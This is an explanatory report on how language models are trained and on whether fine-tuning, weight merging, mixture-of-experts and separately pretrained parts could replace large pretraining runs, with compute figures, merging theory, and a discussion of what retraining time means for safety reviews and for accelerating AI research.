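# Modular composition and fine-tuning as alternatives to large pretraining runs

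## How AI models are built, and what could replace a large training run

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A developer who wants a better model can start from random weights and do a large training run. The developer can also start from existing weights, its own or another company's, and train them further, add to them, or combine them with the weights of other models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer the second way.

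The choice affects safety reviews as well as a developer's budget. A large run takes weeks or months, which limits how often a new model can appear. The end of the run is also an obvious time for a safety review, in which a developer, an outside tester or a regulator completes tests, reports and decisions before anyone uses or releases the model. If reworking old models gives results as good as starting afresh, new models could arrive faster than anyone reviews them.

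### From random weights to a released model

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow one model through the whole process. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many days each stage took for the larger version, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which developers train models).

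Pretraining comes first. The program reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the right token more likely. For the 32-billion version, pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, scientific papers and code. It took nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes. The result is a base model, the starting point for later training. It continues text fluently and has absorbed many facts, but it does not reliably answer questions and may respond to one by writing more questions.

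Mid-training, also called continued pretraining, continues the same prediction exercise on a different corpus. Olmo's mid-training corpus had 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. In trial runs, a model trained on a mixture heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on the developers' mathematics tests, compared with 27.5 for one trained on a mixture heavy in general questions and answers, but it scored more than eight points lower on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences. Ettinger and colleagues chose a compromise mixture. They also ran mid-training twice, with different random seeds, and averaged the two sets of weights, which raised the mathematics score by 2.9 points over one run and 1.6 over the other. About another day of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model can take in at once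 from roughly 8,000 tokens to 65,000.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, many of which include long written-out reasoning. This turns a text predictor into a model that responds to requests. The developers trained four versions at different learning rates (the size of each change to the weights), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then kept two and once again merged them. A short stage of preference tuning follows, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

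Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a checker scores them, for instance by running the code or comparing the result with a known answer, and training makes the choices that led to high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. Olmo's averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs that update the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts. The RL stage added 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction-following and 5 or 6 on complex reasoning.

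The developers test the model throughout this process because they must pick a checkpoint before each new stage. After supervised fine-tuning alone, evaluation and merging took about 12 hours. The full process took 56 days, from the first training step to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, and the cluster would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. However, these tests measure ability, and the developers use them to decide which version to keep. A safety review covers different questions, such as what harm a malicious user could do with the model, and faster training does not by itself shorten that review.

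The table sets the elapsed times from Ettinger and colleagues beside the GPU-hours from Morrison and colleagues, for the 32-billion reasoning model.

| Stage | What changes | Elapsed time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random weights become a general text predictor | about 44 days | 1,050,000 |
| Mid-training | More skill in chosen subjects | 1.5 days | 29,000 |
| Long-context extension | The model can use longer inputs | about 1 day | 23,000 |
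| Supervised fine-tuning | The model answers requests and reasons first | about 2 days | 18,000 |
| Preference tuning | Better answers gain on worse ones | 18 hours per set of trials, several days in practice | 700 |
| Reinforcement learning | Successful ways of solving problems become more frequent | about 5 days, later 21 more | 96,000 |

The two accounts agree only roughly. After the first release, the developers continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the table lists for the whole RL stage. By either figure, RL used about a tenth as much compute as pretraining.

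Pretraining took about 86% of the GPU-hours in the final runs. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a higher share for another model with its own pretraining run, with 235,000 of about 250,000 GPU-hours going to pretraining and 4,000 to post-training. Post-training accounts for 1.6% of that model's GPU-hours but only about 0.6% of its FLOP (single arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training compute), because GPUs do little arithmetic per hour while they generate text.

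These figures overstate the saving from reuse because they cover only the runs that produced the final model, and omit trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings. Across both sizes of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of 8.3 million GPU-hours to such development work. When this work is included, pretraining's share falls from 86% to 49%, while mid-training's share (which includes tests of data mixtures) rises to 30% and RL's to 17%. A team given the pretrained weights would therefore have saved about half of its computing, rather than 86%.

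AI companies also appear to spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The estimates have wide margins of error. They are also in dollars, and the split in FLOP could differ because experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do.

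### Forms of reuse

Full fine-tuning continues training on narrower data or tasks and may change every weight. It is the most flexible form of reuse, but it can still take a lot of compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL. Two thirds of that went to mid-training on more than 970 billion tokens. The total is a twentieth of the GPU-hours for Olmo's pretraining, though on newer chips, and it excludes discarded runs and the training of the original model. At the upper end, *Thomson* (2026) reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, about eight times the total for EngGPT2, including its pretraining.

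An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the base model stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). One base model can serve many tasks because each task needs only its own small adapter file.

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one model of the same size, either by averaging them or by adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to each model's weights (the model's task vector). The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its sources, whereas an ensemble, which runs all of them and pools their answers, takes as much as all of them together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls a shared base model the most important condition for successful merging. Plain averaging of networks that started from different random weights typically produces a network that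 performs very badly.

A mixture-of-experts model contains several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. Developers usually train the experts together. In the modular version, each expert starts as a separate model for one domain, and developers add the router later. Joining layers is a cruder method in which a developer feeds the output of layers from one model into layers from another, usually with some extra training so that they work together.

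Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, or of several at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its 2026 flagship model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first made separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and other domains, each by supervised fine-tuning and RL from the same base. It then trained a single student on the student's own answers, moving its probabilities for every token towards those of more than ten teachers, with the relevant specialist guiding each kind of task. DeepSeek says it chose this over merging weights because merging often reduces performance.

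### A strong claim and a weak one

People who expect reuse to matter may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that tuned and recombined parts can replace new large runs, so models would keep improving even if pretraining stopped. The weak claim is that large runs will continue, but there will be fewer of them per release because each base model will support more products and more versions of each product.

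Olmo 3.1 fits the weak claim, since it added three weeks of RL to the previous release and involved no new pretraining. DeepSeek-V4 also fits, despite its modular post-training, because all its specialists come from a base model that DeepSeek had just pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. That base model scored 55.2 on a test of short factual questions, compared with 28.3 for the company's previous one. A smaller base model from the same generation scored only 30.1, so much of the gain probably came from size, which fine-tuning and averaging don't change.

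Even so, the balance between training stages has shifted toward RL. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) judged that returns to more RL looked better than returns to more pretraining, and guessed that the RL run for OpenAI's o3 had used about as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4. It left open whether more pretraining had stopped yielding gains or whether nobody had yet followed a much larger pretraining run with good RL. In a later experiment, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to devote to RL rose from about 20% for models of 50 million weights to about 28% for models of 680 million, which still leaves most of the budget for pretraining. Those models are tiny, so the trend may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

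Evidence for the weak claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the strong one. A company that never pretrains anything may still depend on others for new base models, and in that case the industry as a whole needs large runs as much as before. Supporting the strong claim would require a line of models that keeps pace with the best over several releases without getting a new base model from anyone.

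### What the evidence has to settle

Can a developer match the quality of a newly trained model by fine-tuning or recombining existing ones? Is this faster once the time spent on experiments and testing is included? Can a safety review of the parts replace a review of the whole model?

The speed of any alternative should be compared with the length of a large training run at a leading company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, uses three months as an illustrative figure. It estimates that training times for leading models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach about nine months around 2027, the point beyond which a longer run stops making economic sense. Skipping a large run could save a lot of calendar time even where it saves only half the computing.

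*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) lists among the advantages of modules that developers can update one locally without affecting the rest of the network. This is true of the weights, but not necessarily of the model's behaviour. A frozen base model with a new adapter gives different answers from the base model alone, so someone has to check whether the results of earlier safety tests still apply.

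Theory can give the conditions under which separately trained parts should combine well, and an upper limit on how much reuse can save. Experiments are needed to show whether real models meet those conditions. Controlled experiments provide the best evidence on quality, and on whether safety training survives later changes, because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. However, most of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones that worry reviewers.

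Industry records of release dates and estimated training compute cover the largest models, so they are the natural place to look for a change in pace. But they are sparse, and they cannot show what a company would have achieved without reuse. Denain and Wu could add MiniMax and Z.ai to their estimate for OpenAI only because both companies had disclosed their compute spending in order to go public. Case reports on single products show what is possible, but companies advertise their successes, and the reports rarely include the cost of the reused base model.

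Laws and company policies specify which changes require a developer to repeat safety tests, but not whether those tests find anything. That information has to come from the testers, who can report how many days they had, which version they received and what they missed. Few such accounts exist, and they come disproportionately from releases where something went wrong.

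## Theory: why separately trained parts can be combined, and what reuse saves

A developer who has fine-tuned one copy of a base model on mathematics and another on law could get one model with both skills by training the base model on both datasets. Merging avoids this extra training by combining the weights of the two fine-tuned models with simple arithmetic, such as averaging. This works well for some pairs of neural networks and fails completely for others, and much of the theory is an attempt to explain why.

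### Task vectors and interference

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base's, so it is a list with one number for each weight. Adding the whole list back to the base reproduces the fine-tuned model. Adding several lists produces a merged model:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₖτₖ

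Here τ₁ to τₖ are the task vectors for k tasks, and each λ scales its vector. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses this version, with a separate scale for each task. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used one scale for the whole sum and chose it by testing several values on examples held back from training. Plain averaging is the special case in which every λ equals 1/k, so the average of two specialists contains half of each one's changes, and the average of ten contains a tenth.

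A toy model with two base weights, (1.0, 2.0), illustrates the sum. Fine-tuning on mathematics raises the first weight to 1.6, so its task vector is (+0.6, 0). Fine-tuning on law raises the second weight to 2.5, so its task vector is (0, +0.5). Adding both task vectors to the base weights, each with a scale of 1, gives merged weights of (1.6, 2.5), which preserves both changes in full.

Suppose fine-tuning on law also lowers the first weight, from 1.0 to 0.6. The law vector becomes (−0.4, +0.5), the sum of the two vectors is (+0.2, +0.5), and the merged weights are (1.2, 2.5). The merged first weight of 1.2 matches neither the mathematics model's 1.6 nor the law model's 0.6. Researchers call this interference. Changing the scales doesn't solve the problem, because any setting that restores one specialist's value moves the weight further from the other's.

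Even the first example could go wrong in a real network. Legal questions also pass through the first weight, which is now 1.6, although the law model learned its task with that weight at 1.0. Clean addition therefore also requires that the change for mathematics have little effect on the answers to legal questions.

This should hold roughly when the changes are small, because over a short enough distance a network's output changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights. The effect of two changes together is then close to the sum of their separate effects. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a similar pattern at each layer inside the network, where the internal signals of a model with two added task vectors are approximately the sum of the signals in two models with one task vector each. The paper derives this approximation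 from an assumed linearity and then checks it on trained models, but it is not guaranteed to hold for an arbitrary pair of specialists.

Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors on eight image tasks, ranging from recognising satellite pictures to reading traffic signs. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on each task, and then merged the resulting specialists. Merges of two tasks kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight, which replaced eight models with one, kept 91.2%. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says a merged model should ideally match the separate specialists, and judges that current ways of combining task vectors do not yet achieve the method's full potential.

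They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the direction of a task vector carries specific information about behaviour.

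Gains from other people's models were much smaller. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text model, on four language tasks and found 427 compatible models in a public library. For each task, they added the most helpful task vector from those models, which raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. A large gain was unlikely because they were adding unrelated training to a model that had already learned its task. Still, the result is a reason for caution about assembling a leading model from other people's published models.

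Combining task vectors can sometimes replace missing data. Ilharco and colleagues built a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp reviews. They took the task vector for labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference between two vectors produced by training on unlabelled text from each site. With a mid-sized T5, accuracy rose from 92.3% for the Amazon classifier to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on labelled Yelp data. The method closed more than half of the gap, but the gap was small and the two tasks were almost the same.

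Most pairs of task vectors in the image experiments were nearly at right angles. The exceptions came from similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits. When two vectors are at right angles, adding one doesn't change the overall movement along the other, but individual weights can still conflict. For example, (+0.3, +0.3) and (+0.3, −0.3) are at right angles, but their sum is (+0.6, 0), so the first weight moves twice as far as either specialist moved it and the second returns to its base value. Whether the model keeps both skills then depends on how much each skill relies on the second weight, which the angle does not measure.

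### Why a shared starting point matters

Merging two models by averaging gives the midpoint of the straight line between their weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured the error rate at 30 evenly spaced points along this line. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two end points. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, and any blend of them works about as well as they do.

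Frankle and colleagues first made two copies of an image classifier with identical random starting weights and trained both on the same data, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations to them. Both copies learned the task, but for every network except the smallest, error along the line between their weights rose to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained a single network for a while before copying it. Error along the line stayed low if the copies separated after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network, and after 20% for ResNet-50, a larger one. Early training had apparently settled which region of possible weights the network would end up in, so later differences in data order no longer mattered.

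Fine-tuned language models separate much later than this, after pretraining, so the result suggests that they should usually be connected. However, Frankle and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on a single task. Models fine-tuned for law and for mathematics learn from different data, which makes them more likely to move apart.

Averaging networks that started from separate random weights fails partly because the units inside a layer have no fixed order. Suppose unit 1 of one network responds to cats and unit 2 to cars, while another network has learned the same detectors in the opposite positions. Both networks work, but if a developer averages them position by position, each unit responds half to cats and half to cars, and the resulting network can no longer tell them apart. A layer with only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, so two networks that started separately are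 very unlikely to match by chance. Fine-tuned copies of one base model inherit the same order and normally keep it.

Song and Zheng describe methods that try to match the units of unrelated networks before averaging the networks. Even after a good match, typical signal strength can differ between the two networks, so a further correction may be necessary. The theory offers stronger support for merging simple networks than for merging language models. According to Song and Zheng, the proof in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) covers sufficiently wide two-layer networks. In practice, therefore, anyone merging large models still needs parts with a common base.

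Distance matters as well as origin. Training tries to reduce a model's loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. Song and Zheng give a bound for the average of two models:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × (distance between the models)²

L limits how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. If the distance between the models doubles, the upper bound on the damage quadruples, though the actual damage can be much smaller. The bound assumes that both models have the same loss function, but specialists in different subjects have different ones.

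The same assumption about curvature gives a bound that fits specialists better. If the mathematics model is at a minimum of the mathematics loss and a developer adds the full law vector to it, that loss can rise by at most L/2 times the squared length of the law vector. The vector tends to grow longer as the law specialist trains, so the more one team trains its part, the more it can damage another team's.

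*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports evidence of this effect. It compared merges of specialists trained for too long, for the best length of time, or for a deliberately short time, using both image and text models. Prolonged training made the merged models worse across architectures, datasets and merging methods. The title suggests that memorisation is the cause, meaning that late training teaches a specialist the details of particular examples, which helps little on new questions but still changes the weights. The paper also cites earlier work that found most of the benefit of task vectors comes from the first pass through the data, and proposed alternating one pass of training with one round of merging.

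In one check, Frankle and colleagues gave some pairs of copies a full new course of training after separation and found the same barrier as with a shorter course. This seems to conflict with the point above, but those copies were learning the same task from the same images. Extra training probably does little to hinder combining two models that are learning the same task, but hinders it more when their tasks differ.

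Developers have to balance the quality of a specialist against its usefulness as a part. If they stop training early, the specialist may not have learned everything it could. Alternating training with merging keeps the models close together, but the teams then have to exchange weights after every pass, so their work is no longer really separate.

### TIES, DARE and routing

To reduce interference, researchers edit the task vectors before adding them. *TIES-Merging* (2023) first sets the small changes in each vector to zero, on the view that they contribute little to a task but can still cause interference. For each weight, it then chooses a positive or negative sign and combines only the changes with that sign.

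Suppose four specialists changed the same weight by +0.6, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.01. A plain average is about +0.18, smaller than any of the three substantial changes. TIES removes the +0.01, discards the −0.4 because the positive changes outweigh it, and averages the other two to get +0.55. The two specialists that agree keep nearly all of their change. The third loses its change entirely, so if that weight was important for its task, the merged model will do worse there. Any rule that chooses a single sign has this limitation when specialists conflict.

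Merging also leaves choices to the developer. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) describes merging models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Its version of TIES chooses signs by majority vote and takes a weighted average of the remaining changes. The developers also ran an automated search for the weight to give each model. This search needs no training, but it requires repeated tests of candidate models, so merging takes more computation than applying the formula once.

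DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), randomly deletes some of the changes in a task vector and enlarges the rest. If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten, which keeps the expected change at each weight the same. The internal signals of the tested language models stayed very close to the originals, with a similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Deleting without enlarging usually gave worse results, and the gap widened as the deleted share grew. Fine-tuning evidently spreads its effect over many more weights than necessary.

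This makes collisions rarer. If DARE keeps a random 10% of each of two task vectors, they overlap on only 1% of the weights. But each collision is ten times as large, and the expected sum of the two vectors is unchanged. DARE therefore doesn't remove a systematic conflict, in which two tasks push many weights in opposite directions. Developers can apply DARE to each model and then merge the results with TIES or another method.

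Routing avoids the addition. A mixture-of-experts model keeps the specialists' weights separate, so two specialists can hold different values for the same weight.

That removes much of the reason to stop training early. *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging* (2024) used saved checkpoints from fine-tuning as experts, and found that checkpoints from the later half of a run gave a stronger model, especially in mathematics and code. With plain merging, longer training tends to hurt. Longer training can also weaken some abilities in a single model. In the paper's ordinary fine-tuned models with adapters, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 40.3 to 45.7 between one and four passes through the data, while the score on trivia questions fell from 60.5 to 50.2. A router can send trivia questions to another expert, if it recognises them and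 if that expert can still answer them. This requires a larger model and additional training for the router.

### What adding parts one at a time saves

The case for reuse on cost grounds comes from repeated updates. Suppose that a developer wants to add k domains to a model, one after another, and that training on each domain costs c. If every addition means retraining on all the domains so far, the first costs c, the second 2c, the third 3c, and the last kc. The total is

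c(1 + 2 + 3 + … + k) = ck(k + 1)/2

The formula follows from pairing the first term with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each of the k/2 pairs adds up to k + 1. If the developer trains only the new part each time, every addition requires c and the total is ck.

| Domains added | Retraining on all domains each time | Training only the new part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | 1 |
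| 4 | 10c | 4c | 2.5 |
| 10 | 55c | 10c | 5.5 |

The ratio is (k + 1)/2, so it grows with the number of separate updates. Training on all ten domains in a single run takes 10c, the same as training ten separate parts. Training in two batches of five takes 5c for the first and 10c for the second, or 15c in total. Reuse therefore saves the most for a company that releases new versions often, and saves nothing for one that waits until all its data is ready.

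Full retraining is also a compute-intensive baseline. A developer can continue training the same model on each new domain, mixing in a small sample of the older data, which takes only a little more compute than ck. However, the model may lose earlier abilities as it learns something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The advantage of separate parts over this method is more that they protect against forgetting than that they save compute.

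The formula also leaves out the base model. Suppose every domain needed as much compute as all of Olmo 3's mid-training, which Morrison and colleagues put at about 29,000 GPU-hours. Ten additions would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours with full retraining and 290,000 with separate parts. Pretraining the base model took another 1,050,000, which raises the totals to roughly 2.6 million and 1.3 million and reduces the saving from more than fivefold to twofold. A company that downloads a free base model keeps the larger saving.

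Testing reduces the saving further. A new part can affect answers in any domain, particularly after merging, so a careful developer tests all the domains after each addition. With either training method, k additions require k(k + 1)/2 domain tests. If testing a domain takes a tenth of the resources needed to train on it, ten additions require 15.5c with separate parts and 60.5c with full retraining. If testing takes as much as training, they require 65c and 110c, and the ratio between the two methods falls to 1.7, from 5.5 without testing. These tests cover only one domain at a time. Ten domains form 45 pairs, and a safety reviewer may need to know what a model can do with two of them together, for example chemistry and the ability to plan a long task.

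With routing, the developer also has to train the router again after adding each expert, usually on examples from all the domains. The router is small, so each round takes little compute, but the amount of data grows with the number of experts. The finished model also needs more memory. A model that stores ten experts and uses two for each token does only the computation of two, but has to keep all ten available. The cost of the extra memory continues for as long as people use the model, and can eventually exceed what the developer saved in training.

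Changing the base model can eliminate the saving. Task vectors and experts are specific to the base they were trained from, so moving to a better base generally means training every part again. Doing so after ten domains adds 10c, which doubles the total for separate parts. If the developer changed bases with every new domain, it would train one part, then two, then three, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55c, the same as full retraining. The saving depends on keeping the same base for many updates, which can leave the developer behind competitors with a newer one.

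### Retraining time and the speed of AI research

The update formula includes compute but not calendar time. Time matters especially if AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. A better algorithm would then help produce a better AI researcher, which could find the next algorithm sooner, and progress might accelerate. But if every improvement requires a new training run of several months, each cycle will take at least that long.

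Tom Davidson examined this in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems automate AI research and their software improves faster and faster without more chips. Davidson gets quite different answers from a short theoretical argument and a spreadsheet model.

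Software counts as having doubled when developers need half as much compute to train an equally good model. Davidson's central estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or above ten. He then adds retraining as a separate step after research, so developers have to halve the time for both steps to double the pace of the whole cycle. Five doublings halve the research time. Developers use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time, rather than a more capable model in the same time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer than it would without retraining.

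In general, N doublings become N + 1, so retraining matters little unless acceleration was going to be fast. With N = 1, it doubles the number of doublings. The argument exaggerates the delay by treating research and training as sequential, since researchers can keep working during a run. But it also assumes that developers can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips, and Davidson says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't.

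The spreadsheet model begins when AI has fully automated AI research and a company has just used 10^29 FLOP to train a model in 100 days. In the version with retraining, the company then uses half of its training compute to find better algorithms and half to train the model continuously. In the version without retraining, it uses all of that compute to find better algorithms, and every improvement takes effect immediately.

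In the first version, the old training run slows early progress. After 60 days, each new FLOP of training is worth four of the original ones, but the total has risen only from 1.0 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29, because most of it still comes from the original 100 days of less efficient training. The model is therefore not much better at research, although the algorithms have improved greatly. The total reaches 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and grows much faster from then on.

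Each result is the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model. Davidson expects real progress to reach some limit first, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

| Doublings needed to double the pace (N) | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
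| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With N = 3 and a 100-day first run, retraining makes the process about three times as long, compared with a third longer in the theoretical argument. Davidson attributes the difference to the starting conditions. In the spreadsheet, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but training runs still take as long as they did then. The theoretical argument assumes that developers have been shortening their runs as progress sped up, so runs are already short by that point and cause little delay. The 30-day results fit this explanation, since retraining then makes the process only about twice as long. The spreadsheet is therefore more relevant for people who expect a sudden jump to automated research, and the theory for those who expect a gradual change.

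Part of the remaining gap may come from how the model divides compute. The version with retraining has half as much compute for research as the version without it. If research output is proportional to compute, that would double the time even if training were instantaneous. The comparison would then overstate how much of the delay comes from waiting for runs to finish.

For the reuse of models, it matters which version describes fine-tuning. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways to run a model among the improvements that need no retraining, and adds "perhaps also fine-tuning". His hesitation seems right. Fine-tuning avoids another pretraining run, but Olmo 3.1's post-training still took weeks, which is closer to the 30-day run than to no run. The strong claim for reuse also depends on how far a company can improve a model without replacing its base, and the spreadsheet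 sets no limit on this.

Davidson calls the work a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The table shows training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, rising 13-fold by day 200, but the text gives a hundredfold increase. The general pattern, that long training runs delay acceleration more when it would otherwise be fast, is more reliable than any particular number of months.

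Davidson also mentions a version of the model by Ege Erdil, a researcher who studies AI progress, in which every new AI model is trained from scratch. In Davidson's own spreadsheet, training keeps adding to what the AI model has already learned, so it is closer to endless continued training than to a series of fresh pretraining runs, despite the note's title. Training from scratch should be slower, because the compute spent on the previous model no longer counts.

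A later Forethought paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), challenges a more basic assumption. In it, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that models of continuous growth obscure the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. If this time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains are. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the length of the first. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shorten the rounds indefinitely. Once they reach the minimum, growth may settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off.

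Ord points out that generation times vary enormously. An AI system can revise its own scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds, whereas improving pretraining takes months. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

Fine-tuning lies between these two, and the same argument may apply to it. Suppose the first round of tuning on a fixed base adds 8 points to some score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. Three rounds add 14 points, and further rounds can never bring the total above 16. Shorter rounds would let the developer approach that limit sooner but would not raise it. A better base might raise it, but experiments are needed to measure how quickly the gains from tuning run out on a real base.

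Ord does not think any of this makes fast progress safe. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a year would bring a decade's worth of progress. He suggests it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Separate figures for the two would show whether a company had shortened its large runs or was releasing more versions between them.

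## Experiments on pretraining a model in separate parts

Pretraining takes so long partly because all the chips work on the same model and exchange results after every update. Adding chips therefore adds communication, and a single failed chip can halt the run. If developers could pretrain parts of a model separately, they could train those parts in parallel and might reuse some of them in a later model.

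Since 2022, researchers have tested several ways to pretrain a model in separate parts. Most begin with an ordinary pretraining run and split the model only afterwards, so the amount of training before the split matters as much as the final score.

### Separate models for separate domains

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained language models on eight kinds of text, including web pages and US court opinions. They first trained one model on all eight, which they call the seed phase. They then made eight copies and trained each on one kind of text, with no communication between the copies. "Merge" here means only that the finished models join a collection, with their weights kept separate.

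To predict a token, the system runs several of the models and averages their probabilities, giving more weight to models that predicted the preceding text well. Suppose a legal model and a news model start with equal weight, and the legal model assigned the preceding text four times the probability the news model did. The legal model then gets a weight of 0.8 and the news model 0.2. If they assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to the next token, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

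Li and colleagues compared the collection with a single standard model trained for the same number of updates. They used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. With models of 1.3 billion weights and half of the updates spent on the seed phase, the collection averaged 14.6 across 16 domains, and the single model averaged 16.3. Half of the domains were absent from the training data.

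The collection had eight times as many weights as the baseline, but size alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers divided the same text among eight models at random, perplexity was 18.9, worse than for the single model. Training the copies separately was also faster, with 33% more updates per second than the single model at 1.3 billion weights but only 5% more at 125 million, because communication slows larger runs more.

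The best-known result comes from a larger collection of 64 models, each with about 350 million weights, for a total of 22.4 billion. The collection performed about as well as a standard 1.3-billion-weight model trained with roughly 2.5 times the compute (6,144 GPU-hours against 2,565). The result therefore doesn't show that separate training can match a single model of 22.4 billion weights.

Much of the saving came from reusing models already in the collection. The researchers added domains in four batches and started each new model from a weighted average of the existing ones, so later models needed only 20 to 40 GPU-hours each. Extra computation when the models are used offsets part of this saving. Running the eight most relevant models gave nearly the full performance, but this still uses about 2.8 billion weights per token, twice as many as the baseline.

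Li and colleagues also tried leaving out the seed phase. Averaging the weights of the resulting models failed, with perplexities in the thousands, even though every copy had the same random starting weights. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' results for image classifiers. Averaging the predictions still worked. At 1.3 billion weights per model, the collection without a seed phase reached a perplexity of 15.6, worse than with the seed phase but better than the single model's 16.3.

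This is true pretraining in parts from the beginning. However, each model had to learn ordinary grammar and common facts separately, and the result was eight models rather than one.

### Turning the branches into one model

A set of independent models is awkward to improve further because supervised fine-tuning and RL normally work on a single network. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta, 2024) addressed this by combining the separate models into a single mixture-of-experts model. The work started from Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

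The researchers made three copies of the original model and trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which then processes each token separately. The researchers kept the feedforward parts of all four models, including the original, as experts and averaged everything else. They added a router that picks two of the four experts for each token, and trained the assembled model on another 80 billion tokens drawn from all the domains.

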